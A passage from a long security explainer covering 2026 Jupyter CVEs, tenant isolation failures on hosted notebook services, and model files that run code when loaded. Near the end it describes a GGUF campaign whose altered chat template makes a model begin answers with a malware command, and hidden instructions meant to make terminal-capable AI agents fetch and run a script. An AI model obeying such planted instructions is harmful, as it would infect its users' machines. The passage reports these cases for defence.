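This feature led to two flaws that the developers disclosed in spring 2026. In CVE-2026-42557, the sanitiser let buttons keep the attributes that name a command and its inputs. JupyterLab's command linker listened for clicks anywhere on the page and ran the named command without checking whether the button came from JupyterLab or from the notebook. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MQCG-5X36-VFCG* (2026), a button in saved output could look identical to a real control, and it appeared as soon as the file opened, with no kernel running. One click could run code in an available kernel, which the victim would see and might stop in time. It could also delete files, which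 might go unnoticed for longer.

Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported CVE-2026-40171, a flaw that let attackers steal access tokens. A disguised control in a notebook could use JupyterLab's help extension to run an attacker's script, again after one click. With the stolen token, the attacker could read and change files, run code in kernels and open terminals. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026), classes the flaw partly as redirection to an untrusted site, which suggests that the extension opened an address without checking it properly.

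JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Jupyter Notebook 7.5.6 fix both flaws and add a setting that turns off command links. Tenable's *CVE-2026-40171* (2026) lists this setting as a workaround, but according to the advisory it exists only in the patched versions. People who can't update can disable the help extension, which stops the token theft but not the other flaw.

### Converted notebooks without a sandbox

A Jupyter server can use nbconvert to turn a notebook into a web page. By default, nbconvert doesn't sanitise the output, which is reasonable for people converting their own work. But the server delivered the page from its own origin, so a script in the page ran with the user's authority. Jupyter's signatures didn't prevent this, because nbconvert put the saved output into the page unfiltered whether or not the user had trusted the notebook.

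This flaw, CVE-2026-44727, results from a missing sandbox instruction in the Content Security Policy, a list of restrictions that a server sends with a page. The instruction makes the browser treat the page as if it came from an unrelated site.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53454* (2026) describes an attack that requires the victim to visit, while logged in, the address at which the server converts the attacker's file. A link in a message could take them there, and no further click is needed. The attacker must first get the file into a folder that the server can read, which an ordinary account on a shared system may allow. A victim who opens the converted page because it looks like a safe, static copy also triggers the attack.

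Jupyter Server 2.20.0 adds the sandbox. Scripts still run, so interactive charts can work, but the scripts can no longer read the server's cookies or use the victim's login. Operators who can't change the installed software can achieve the same effect by editing the server's configuration file.

Many teams get their notebook server inside a container image and depend on the image's supplier for security fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists a dozen images in Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.4, a platform for machine-learning teams, that needed new builds.

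### A settings file that runs code

The hostile file in CVE-2026-73417 is a settings file, overrides.json, rather than a notebook. JupyterLab users can share their display preferences in it, and two of those preferences control the margins of a side-by-side view. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026), JupyterLab inserted their values into the page's styling without checking them, so a crafted value could run as code.

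The advisory, reproduced in Docker's *GHSA-pppj-hq3g-57pj*, describes two ways the file can get into JupyterLab. A user can import it with a button in the settings editor, expecting it to change only how JupyterLab looks. On a shared file system, an attacker who can write to a folder from which JupyterLab loads settings can put the file there, and JupyterLab applies it at the next start without any action by the victim.

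JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 fix the flaw, and the advisory offers no workaround for older versions. The advisory's text mentions only version 4.5 and later, but GitLab's *GHSA-pppj-hq3g-57pj* (2026) lists every version from 3.3.0 as affected, so users of versions before 4.5 should update too. GitLab dates the advisory to 22 July, but the CVE record did not appear until 13 August because GitHub had a backlog of CVE numbers to assign. As with Marimo's flaw, scanners that rely on CVE numbers lagged, this time by three weeks.

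### Why the severity scores differ

Vulnerability databases score flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage is possible, and a formula converts the answers into the score. Versions 3 and 4 use different formulas. For the conversion flaw, OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists two scores under version 3 alone.

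| Flaw | CVSS 4 | CVSS 3 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40171 (disguised control) | 8.4 | 6.1 | Tenable |
| CVE-2026-44727 (converted notebook) | 9.3 | 9.0 and 5.4 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-73417 (settings file) | 8.6 | 9.6 | OSV and GitLab |

Red Hat scored the conversion flaw 9.0. The 5.4 score uses the same ratings for how an attacker gets in and differs only in rating the damage as low. Red Hat's score is the better guide because an injected script can run commands on a notebook server. CISA also rates the technical impact as total. The low damage rating may suit an ordinary website, where a script might alter a page or read some account details. Debian's *CVE-2026-44727* nevertheless calls the flaw a "minor issue", and Debian has postponed the fix for two older releases.

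The severity score of 6.1 for the disguised control is also based on little damage, which is hard to reconcile with an advisory that describes a complete account takeover. The 8.4 score is odd for a different reason. It is based on the attacker already having high privileges, when the attack only requires somebody to open a file and click. CVE-2026-42557 is rated the same way except that the attacker needs no privileges, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2537* (2026) lists its score as 8.6.

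For the settings file, both assessors describe nearly the same attack, and most of the gap between their scores comes from the formulas. Version 3 raises the score when a flaw in one component gives access to another. Version 4 rates damage to other systems separately, and the assessor who used it recorded almost none. Both assessors assume that the victim imports the file, so neither score covers the attack through a shared folder.

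These scores don't measure how often attacks happen. CISA knew of no exploitation of the conversion flaw on 23 June, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) contains the same finding for the settings flaw on 14 August. But such attacks are hard to observe. Honeypots like Sysdig's Marimo servers record people who connect to them, but they miss attacks that depend on a user opening a hostile notebook, because nobody uses them for work.

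### What the 2025 study counted

In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Wenyuan Jiang and three colleagues looked for bugs in notebooks and security flaws in the software that runs them. To study the notebooks, they started with the 1,000 most popular Jupyter repositories on GitHub and kept 376 that were active and used for development, which contained 8,647 notebooks with 587,381 changes. They added 1,038 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and examined 230 bugs by hand.

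For the security part, the researchers collected 40,962 changes from 156 repositories belonging to the JupyterHub, Jupyter Server and JupyterLab organisations. A keyword search of the descriptions narrowed these to 400. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to match 323 of them to a standard list of software weaknesses, and checked the matches by hand. Most came from automatic vulnerability scans in one repository, and after further checks 62 genuine security fixes remained.

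Nineteen of the 62 repaired a failed protection. Fourteen of those 19 concerned cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send commands to the server. Another 17 of the 62 concerned access control, and only four belonged to the category that includes cross-site scripting. The researchers also collected 60 CVE reports from 2015 to 2024. Most of the reports rated high or critical concerned web security or access control.

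The researchers found no security issues in the notebooks themselves, only in the infrastructure. The 2026 flaws are consistent with this, because in each case a file carried the attack but the flaw was in the software that displayed or loaded it. The finding is much weaker evidence that notebooks on the web are safe, because popular repositories and competition entries are unlikely to contain malicious files. The researchers also compared versions of a notebook by extracting its Python code, which leaves out the saved output, where a hostile script would be.

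### Live co-editing and shared folders

Jupyter's trust model becomes a nuisance when people share files, because every user has a different key and a notebook that one colleague has run is untrusted when another opens it. Jupyter suggests re-running the notebook, trusting it by hand (which it calls "annoying, but easy") or sharing one signature database across the team. With a shared database, one person's decision to trust a file applies to everyone, so an attacker who takes over one account can get hostile output trusted in all the others.

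The signatures help when somebody replaces a familiar notebook in a shared folder, because the new file doesn't match its signature and its output loses its trusted status. But a colleague's harmless edit has the same effect, and people who see the warning every day will probably learn to dismiss it. The signature also doesn't stop anyone from running the altered code.

With live co-editing, several people can work in the same notebook and see each other's changes as they happen. A user may check a cell and then run a version that someone else has changed in the meantime. If the users share a kernel, they also share its variables.

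Live co-editing also makes it less clear who produced each output. According to Jupyter's documentation, any output produced during an interactive session is trusted, but its advice on collaboration covers only files that people pass to each other. If a co-editing tool extended that trust to a colleague's output, a script in the output could run in everyone's browser without anyone opening a new file. Developers of these tools therefore need to record who ran each cell, and operators should treat permission to edit a live notebook as permission to run code on its server.

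### How well the defences work

Updating fixes the known flaws, but JupyterLab and Jupyter Server are separate packages. A team that updates only JupyterLab may still run a server that delivers converted notebooks without a sandbox.

Sandboxed rendering is the strongest general defence for pages that people only read, because a script that gets past the sanitiser still can't use the victim's login. The script could display a false message or send the reader to another site, but it couldn't open a terminal. The sandbox has to cover every page that displays somebody else's HTML, and CVE-2026-44727 arose because the conversion pages lacked one. Sandboxing is harder inside a live notebook because some output, such as a slider that redraws a chart, has to communicate with the kernel, and hostile output could try to use the same connection.

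A separate web origin for each user limits how far an attack spreads. If a shared system puts everyone's server under one host name, the browser treats them as a single site, and a script in one user's page may be able to send requests to another user's server. Giving each user a subdomain lets the browser enforce a boundary between them. The San Diego centre's Satellite service does this for each notebook. Separate origins don't protect someone who opens a hostile notebook on their own server, because the script runs in that user's origin and can reach their files and kernels.

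Disabling command links removes the feature behind the two button flaws, and has little downside unless a team uses such buttons in its documents. It also guards against commands added by third-party extensions, which GCVE's advisory lists as a further risk. It wouldn't have stopped the conversion flaw or the settings file. Administrators can make the change through overrides.json, so they should make sure ordinary users can't write to the folder that holds it.

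The safest way to read an unfamiliar notebook is in a viewer that has no kernel, on a site with no access to the user's notebook server. A script that runs there can't open a terminal or steal a Jupyter token. Opening the file in JupyterLab without starting a kernel is less safe, because the page is still logged in to the server and a script on it can start one. A viewer also lets the reader examine the code before running it, although hostile code may be hard to spot in a long notebook or may be in a package that the notebook installs.

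## Separating users on shared and cloud-hosted notebooks

Even a fully updated notebook server with a working login lets its users run any code they like. On a shared platform, one of those users may be an attacker or may have opened a malicious file, so the operator has to limit what each user's code can reach.

Blocking dangerous commands would be simpler than separating users but less reliable, because analysts need most of the commands that attackers use, and Python offers many ways to write each one. Even much narrower languages are hard to restrict. Microsoft's cloud database, Azure Cosmos DB, turns queries written in the Gremlin language into program code, and Microsoft had limited what that code could do. *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security vendor Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got past those limits and ran their own commands on Microsoft's servers.

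### The layers of separation

In JupyterHub's default set-up on a single machine, separate operating-system accounts keep users out of each other's folders. The users still share the machine's memory, installed software and operating-system kernel. Anyone who gains root access, through a software flaw or a misconfiguration, can read every user's files and the variables in every running notebook.

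A container gives each user's programs their own view of the files, processes and network. A user who becomes root inside a container doesn't automatically control the machine. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a kernel flaw can let a user escape the container. Excessive privileges, such as access to the Docker socket, can also let a user escape.

A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach another user's virtual machine, and the hypervisor gives attackers far fewer opportunities than a whole operating system does. Virtual machines take longer to start than containers and use more memory.

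Network rules control which addresses a user's code can contact. They should block access to other users' servers and the platform's internal management services, and to most of the internet if the code handles sensitive data. The operator has to enforce these rules outside the user's container, because someone who becomes root inside it may be able to delete any rules set there.

The last layer is the cloud identity. Cloud providers attach roles (sets of permissions) to machines as well as to people. A program on a cloud machine can request a temporary access token for the machine's role from the metadata service, which has an internal address. If ten users' containers run on the same machine and nothing blocks that address, code in any of them can get the same token.

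Lu and Kwong (2020) combined several of these layers for health data on Amazon's cloud in *Securing Your Collaborative Jupyter Notebooks in the Cloud*. Each user gets a container and a cloud role with only the access they need. The container shows the user's home folder and project folders. A gateway handles the login but confirms only that somebody has logged in, so the notebook server then checks that it is the right user.

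In this design a central hub creates the roles for new users, so an attacker who took it over could try to create a role with unlimited access. Lu and Kwong prevent this with a policy that caps the permissions of any role the hub creates. They also keep the hub away from users' files by having a separate, short-lived container prepare the home folders. The weak point is the storage. The host machines mount it for all users together, so someone who broke out of a container could probably read every home folder.

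### From one session to a whole project

A broad cloud role can defeat the other layers of separation between users. If every analyst has a separate virtual machine but all the machines have a role that can read the company's entire storage, an intruder in one machine can copy everyone's data without breaking out of it.

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security vendor XM Cyber, found a case of this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning. When a customer runs a Ray cluster there, Google attaches a service agent to the cluster's main machine. A service agent is an identity that lets a Google service act inside the customer's project, the unit that groups a customer's cloud resources.

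A user with the supposedly read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a terminal with root access. The user could then get the service agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and change data in the project's storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The service agent's role also allowed it to obtain tokens for other identities, but the token's limited scope blocked this.

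Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. The default was still in place in January, so XM Cyber advised customers to remove the relevant permissions from anyone who doesn't need computing access.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports a similar problem in Vertex AI's Agent Engine, which runs language-model agents instead of notebooks. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. Its researchers deployed an agent that requested its own credentials from the metadata service. These credentials let them read every storage bucket in the customer's project and some of Google's private container images. Google told Unit 42 that the credentials could not be used to alter the images used in production. The Hacker News covered the findings on 31 March in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private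 Artifacts* (2026).

Google revised its documentation and suggested that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Both attacks require an account that can already use the customer's project, so they matter when an intruder has taken over a junior analyst's account or when an agent contains code that nobody has reviewed.

### A broad key and a narrow one

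Suppose the insurance company keeps 40 datasets in cloud storage, and the team's letter-sorting model needs only one. An intruder copies the storage credential from the team's kernel at 9:00 on Monday, and the company notices at 9:00 on Thursday. The damage depends on which kind of credential the kernel held:

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived credential |
|---|---|---|
| Data it opens | All 40 datasets | The letters |
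| Permitted actions | Read, change and delete | Read |
| Expiry | When somebody revokes it | One hour after issue |
| Time for which the stolen copy works | 72 hours | One hour at most |

Limiting the credential to one dataset gives more protection than its expiry does. An intruder can copy several thousand letters in minutes, before the credential expires. Software usually renews short-lived credentials automatically, so an intruder who stays in the session can collect a new one every hour until Thursday. But none of these credentials lets the intruder open the other 39 datasets or alter the letters.

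Credential expiry helps against an attacker who has a copy of the credential but has lost access to the session. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May, the attacker first used a stolen AWS key 62 minutes after starting to search for credentials. A credential valid for one hour might have expired by then.

### ChaosDB

Until August 2021, Azure Cosmos DB came with built-in Jupyter notebooks, and each notebook's environment held a credential for the customer's database account. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* compares the account's primary key to a root password. Two Wiz researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, found that they could obtain other customers' primary keys from a notebook in their own account.

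Microsoft ran each notebook in a container. Python code used a restricted account, but C# code ran as root because the process that executed it had root privileges. The firewall rules that blocked Azure's internal addresses were inside the container, so the researchers could delete them as root. They could then contact the host machine's internal services, which supplied 25 certificates with their private keys.

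One certificate gave the researchers access to the system that managed Cosmos DB's containers in that region. The system listed more than 500 customer instances along with their encrypted keys, which another of the certificates could decrypt. The researchers also found more than 100 such systems on the public internet, and the first certificate worked on them too. Each customer had a separate container, but the containers ran on shared machines and management systems that a few certificates could access.

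According to Wiz, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected several thousand customers. Redmondmag's *Azure Cosmos DB Data Exposed* (2021) reported that Microsoft had turned notebooks on for all Cosmos DB databases in February 2021, and Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* adds that Microsoft hadn't made this explicit to customers. Many of those affected may therefore not have known they had notebooks.

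Microsoft turned off the notebooks for everyone. Microsoft's *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that neither the researchers nor anyone else accessed customer data. Wiz writes that it gained access to customers' databases. Both statements can be true only if the researchers obtained the keys without reading any records. Microsoft told notified customers to replace their primary keys. It also recommended network limits and role-based access, which gives each person or program its own permissions and records what it does.

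The notebooks were gone by 2025, but Cosmos DB still had a single signing key that worked for every customer. The Gremlin attack led Wiz to a gateway that could use this signing key to fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. The gateway also enforced customers' network limits, so even databases closed to the internet were exposed. Microsoft blocked the attack within 48 hours of the report in November 2025, but took until July 2026 to finish the redesign that removed the signing key. It found no sign that anyone besides the researchers had used the flaw.

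Wiz concludes that a cloud service needs at least one strong boundary around code that customers control, and that the provider should treat everything inside the boundary as hostile. ChaosDB supports this, since an attacker could use the 25 certificates only because code in a customer's notebook could reach them.

### CosMiss

By August 2022 Microsoft was offering Cosmos DB notebooks again, as a preview. Each user worked in a temporary workspace that Microsoft deleted after an hour. Users in the same region reached their workspaces through a shared web address. A change that month stopped the service from checking whether requests came from a logged-in user, so anyone who knew a workspace's identifier could open the notebooks in it. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the flaw and named it CosMiss.

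According to Microsoft (2022), the flaw existed from 12 August to 6 October, and 99.8 per cent of Cosmos DB customers didn't use notebooks and so were not at risk. The identifier was a random 128-bit number, so even at a billion guesses a second for a full hour, the chance of hitting a particular workspace would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Microsoft searched its logs for the whole period and found no attempts to guess identifiers.

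An attacker could still have got the identifier from a person. It worked as an access token while the login check was missing, but Orca points out that the documentation didn't tell users to keep it secret, so somebody might have pasted it into a message or left it in a screenshot.

Microsoft and Orca disagree about what an attacker could do with the flaw. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker could read and change notebooks, but denies that they could execute them. Orca showed that it could overwrite a program file in the workspace, and that the altered file ran when the user next loaded the page. Orca's account is more convincing because Orca demonstrated each step, and Microsoft doesn't mention this route in its denial. Still, the attack would have reached only one workspace, for at most an hour, and Microsoft says the flaw gave no access to the database itself. Microsoft fixed it within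 about two days of the report by requiring a login token again.

### Hugging Face's hosted models and Spaces

In 2024 Wiz tested the isolation of two Hugging Face services that run customers' uploads. One was the Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing it. Wiz hid code in a private pickle model, uploaded it and asked the service for a prediction. Wiz reports that the code ran in a container on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over many machines.

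The container could contact its host machine's metadata service. The researchers obtained the host's identity, used it to act as one of the cluster's machines, and read secrets they could use to move further into the cluster. Wiz recommended a setting that limits how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel, so that the reply reaches the host but not its containers.

Wiz researchers found that running containers in Spaces were well isolated, but the build stage, where Hugging Face assembles an application from its owner's instructions, was not. Code that ran during a build could download or overwrite any container image in an internal registry that also served other customers, so an attacker could have put their own code into other people's applications. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

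In its main report, Wiz says the researchers could have gained access to other customers' models, but in a shorter summary it claims that they did reach other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. Neither Wiz nor Hugging Face says how many customers were at risk.

Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and put stronger barriers around the areas where models run. It had also recently started using Wiz's products, so the two companies' accounts of the issues are not independent. The reply predates the intrusion into Hugging Face's clusters in July 2026. According to TechTarget, Wiz later reported similar isolation problems at Replicate and SAP AI Core, which also run customers' models.

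### A borrowed identity on Vertex AI Workbench

Vertex AI Workbench, Google's hosted notebook service, can run a notebook with the identity of one named user. Google blocks remote logins and custom containers in this mode to protect that user's credentials. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes how an attacker could still steal those credentials.

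The attacker created a notebook in their own project and named the victim as its user, even if the victim worked for another organisation. If the victim had authorised Workbench and clicked "Open JupyterLab", Google placed the victim's access token in the notebook's metadata. One of Google's start-up scripts reported the notebook's status to a web address that the attacker could choose. The script ran again during an upgrade, and its report then included the token.

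Google's own software put the victim's token on a machine that the attacker had configured, so the attacker never had to break out of a container or a virtual machine. Users therefore have good reason to treat a link to somebody else's hosted notebook as carefully as a request for access to their account.

Tenable reported the flaw on 23 November 2025, and Google told Tenable on 17 February 2026 that the fix was in place. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22149* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-2244, affecting versions from 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026. Google stopped customers from setting the report address and removed the script from new notebook images. The first change matters more because Tenable deliberately started its attack from an older image.

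### What strict isolation costs

Limits on outbound traffic disrupt work from the first day, because analysts install packages from public sites. An operator can run an internal copy of approved packages, but somebody has to review each request while the analyst waits. Allowing one public site through the firewall is quicker but riskier. If that site is a model hub, which accepts uploads as well as downloads, an intruder with their own account there could send the company's data out through it.

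Fresh environments are safer because they leave less for an intruder to find, but they also interrupt work. Lu and Kwong's system shuts down idle containers and restarts them on request. Files in the home folder survive, but variables in the kernel's memory are lost, and the user has to wait for the restart. Microsoft's one-hour workspaces also deleted the notebooks. That limited the harm from CosMiss, but a one-hour workspace would be useless for an overnight training run.

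Sharing work securely is even harder. Lu and Kwong give each project a common folder, which lets colleagues exchange files while their kernels and cloud roles stay separate. Colleagues who work live in a shared kernel can't be separated this way, but they can run a separate container for the project, with a role limited to the project's data. The members then have no protection from each other, but an intruder among them can't use that role to reach the rest of the company's data.

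### What providers and customers each have to do

On a hosted service, only the provider can keep customers' code away from the host machines, the management systems and other customers' keys. Customers could not have fixed the certificates in ChaosDB or added the missing login check in CosMiss, so they depend on the provider to fix such flaws and tell them when to replace their keys. A provider should also tell customers when it turns on a feature that runs code, since they can't secure or disable a notebook they don't know about.

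Customers decide who can open a notebook, which data its role can reach, and what to store in it. Orca notes that developers often leave passwords and private keys there. Narrow roles help even when the provider's isolation fails, because an intruder who reaches the notebook gets only what its role allows. They don't help if the intruder obtains a master key from the provider, as in the Cosmos DB cases. Microsoft advises customers to keep access logs, which at least let them look for connections from unfamiliar addresses.

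The provider and the customer share responsibility for default permissions. Google chose the service agent that a Vertex AI viewer could take over, but it called the behaviour intended and left customers to restrict the access. Customers should therefore check which identity a hosted notebook or cluster receives at creation, and replace it with one that has fewer permissions where the service allows. An institution that runs its own JupyterHub also has the provider's duties, including choosing how to separate its users and blocking access to the metadata service.

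## Models and datasets that run code when loaded

Isolation limits what notebook code can reach, but it doesn't stop users from running hostile code in their own sessions. Just loading a model that looks like a data file can run such code.

Running a model requires its weights, a description of its layers and how they connect, and a way to prepare text or images for them. Some file formats store only the weights, and a library on the user's machine supplies the rest. Others also store Python objects, functions or whole calculations, so loading or using the model can run code written by whoever published the file.

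### How pickle rebuilds a model

To save an object, a Python program must convert it into bytes from which another program can rebuild it. Pickle writes these bytes as a list of instructions. When the file is loaded, a small interpreter called the Pickle Machine carries out the instructions one by one (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that instructions add to or take from.

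Most instructions only create numbers, text and lists. But some import a Python function by name, and others call it. A harmless file could contain these four steps:

1. Import Python's `print` function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "Hello" on the stack as the function's input.
3. Call the function with that input, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

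Anyone who loads this file sees "Hello" on the screen and gets an empty value instead of a model. The greeting appears at step 3, before the loading command returns, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to stop the code from running. A file can also make such a call and then build a working model, so the user may notice nothing. The function runs with the user's permissions, like any other code in the notebook.

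Legitimate models also need function calls during loading. A Python class can define a `__reduce__` method, which specifies a function and its inputs for rebuilding an object. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a class that holds weights specifies a function that reads them from a file. Pickle writes the names of the function and the file into the saved model, then calls the function when the model is loaded. A malicious file uses the same instructions to call a different function, so a loader that blocked every call would also block ordinary models.

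Several other formats also use pickle. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, traditionally puts pickle data inside a ZIP archive. Joblib, which people often use to save scikit-learn models, relies on pickle, and array files from the numerical library NumPy can contain pickled objects.

Programmers have known about the danger since at least 2011, but pickle was still common in March 2025. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models that month in about 45 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those that offered both pickle and the safer safetensors format had another 1.7 billion, but the count doesn't show which file people used.

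### Python files that come with a model

A new kind of model may need calculations that no standard library contains yet, so its publishers supply Python files with the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, came with a file that defined its settings as a Python class. If the user allows it, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads such files and runs them while loading the model, even if the weights are in a safe format.

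*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code, or 1.74 per cent of 2.1 million. The researchers identified them by a tag or by typical file names, so some may load without the custom code. In two much smaller collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository relied on custom loading code.

The researchers then searched the code for weaknesses and signs of malware. One tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for unsafe use of pickle, which is poor practice but not an attack. A search for known malware patterns matched 7 per cent, but more than four-fifths of those matches were to the signature of a 3D drawing file format. The study therefore found little evidence of malicious code in these repositories, though it shows how many of them include a stranger's code for users to run.

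The `trust_remote_code` setting lets models and datasets run custom code when loaded, but some developers misunderstand it. In the forum posts and bug reports that the researchers read, many assumed it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model, which is a separate step that prevents the permission from extending to whatever the publisher uploads later. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms in the study offered comprehensive isolation for custom code during loading.

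### Code inside layers and datasets

Keras, another library for building models, lets an author put a Python function inside a layer, and the saved model can include that function. The `safe_mode` setting stops Keras from loading such functions.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can save a model as a graph of operations, which run when somebody uses the model. Some operations can read or write files or open network connections. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four published attacks that combine these operations, for example to steal a file or give the attacker a way to log in. Ordinary models use the same operations, so blocking them isn't practical. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack through this format in 2025, and none of the malicious models from spring 2026 that Ali and Case list uses it.

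Datasets could once contain programs as well. A publisher who stored data in an unusual layout could add a Python script to download and arrange it, and Hugging Face's Datasets library ran the script on the user's machine. The library later required users to opt in, then dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0, released in July 2025. Loading a dataset can still be risky if the software that reads it has flaws like those used in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

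The settings and defaults differ between libraries:

| What the user loads | Setting that lets its code run | Default |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch model file | `weights_only=False` | Restricted since PyTorch 2.6 |
| Joblib or plain pickle file | None needed | Code runs |
| NumPy array file with pickled objects | `allow_pickle=True` | Blocked |
| Transformers model with its own Python files | `trust_remote_code=True` | Blocked |
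| PyTorch Hub repository | `trust_repo=True` | Warns or asks, depending on version |
| Keras model with a Python function | `safe_mode=False` | Blocked |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | None needed | Operations run when the model is used |
| Dataset with a loading script | `trust_remote_code=True` in older versions | Unsupported since Datasets 4.0 |

The defaults have improved, but they protect only people who run current versions and leave the settings alone. A tutorial may include `trust_remote_code=True` in a line that readers copy, or another library may turn off a protection without warning.

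### Malicious models on public hubs

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used the tool MalHug to search more than 705,000 Hugging Face models for suspicious code and identified 91 as malicious. Ali and Case's more recent system, ModelShield, loads each model on an isolated machine, runs it on made-up input where needed, and records the system calls it makes. It reports a model only if those calls match one of 195 patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending out a similar amount of data.

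Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and none on ModelScope or Kaggle. They continued on Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 among 224,164 models. Both rates are higher than MalHug's, but the methods differ too much for this to show that attacks have increased.

Most of the 41 look like demonstrations. The names of 33 contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and one account uploaded nine of them. Their creators were probably showing that particular scanners would miss a file. When detected, 35 of the 41 had no downloads, and the most downloaded, with 192, was a demonstration with "scanner-bypass" in its name. Such files still run code without permission, so loading them on a work machine is unsafe, but they are weak evidence of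 how many criminals use the hub.

Kellas and colleagues' test set has the same problem. It contains 84 models labelled malicious, some of them synthetic. When Ali and Case ran them, 16 only printed text, and four wrote files such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt" to harmless places.

Ali and Case classify only four of their 146 finds as real malware, two from each period. That is about one in every 82,000 Hugging Face models they tested:

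- A supposed version of the language model Qwen2 opened a connection through which an attacker could type commands. It should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in three days.
- A supposed fine-tuning file collected details about the machine and its user accounts and sent them to outside servers. It had no downloads.
- A supposed version of MiniLM, a small language model, started command shells while loading. It had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of upload.
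- A supposed Llama model searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a connection like the first one's.

Automated programs also download new files, so the download counts don't measure the number of victims. An unknown model received 126 downloads in an hour, which suggests that many of them were automated. The label "real" is also uncertain, because the second model had "test" in its name and a researcher may have uploaded it.

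On the other hand, ModelShield misses some hostile models. It runs models on Linux, so it can't detect an attack that works only on Windows, and it may not trigger code that waits for a certain input or date. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case combined the findings of several scanners, checked the flagged files by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, of which ModelShield had caught five. The true number of malicious models is therefore probably higher than their scans suggest, though they appear to be a tiny share of new uploads. That share may not reflect a user's chance of downloading one, because people don't choose models at random and attackers try to get theirs noticed.

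### Attacks that rely on the user

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. An imitation with almost the same description soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified it as malicious on 7 May. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository had reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours.

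The instructions told users to download the repository and run a script to set up the model. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without editing the repository. It then installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar scripts, most named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

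Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying that the download and like counts "were almost certainly artificially inflated". The number of victims is unknown. Users had to run the script themselves, so a safe weight format or a restricted loader would not have protected them. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran it to treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every credential stored on it.

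A campaign from November 2026 hid malware in GGUF files, which store the weights and settings of language models that people run on their own computers. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes how the attackers added a Windows program after the weights, where the software that runs the model ignores it. Loading an infected file did not run the malware. The attackers also changed the chat template, the text that defines how a user's message becomes input for the model. The new template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran this command extracted the program and started it.

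The researcher who found the campaign, Düzgün, examined 3.27 million public repositories and identified five as malicious, with 2,428 downloads in total. Three of the five belonged to a second campaign, which used hidden instructions to try to make AI agents with terminal access download and run a script. A person would then not need to copy anything. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The count of five can't be compared with Ali and Case's count, because Düzgün looked for hidden programs and instructions, while Ali and Case looked for harmful behaviour on Linux.

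Some attackers use a hub without offering a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog, another security vendor, found 3,501 Spaces and at least 201 model repositories in one campaign in late November 2026. The pages led Roblox players to malware on other sites, and some of the model repositories were empty. Counting these pages as malicious models would greatly exaggerate the danger of loading a model.

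### How far flagged models have spread

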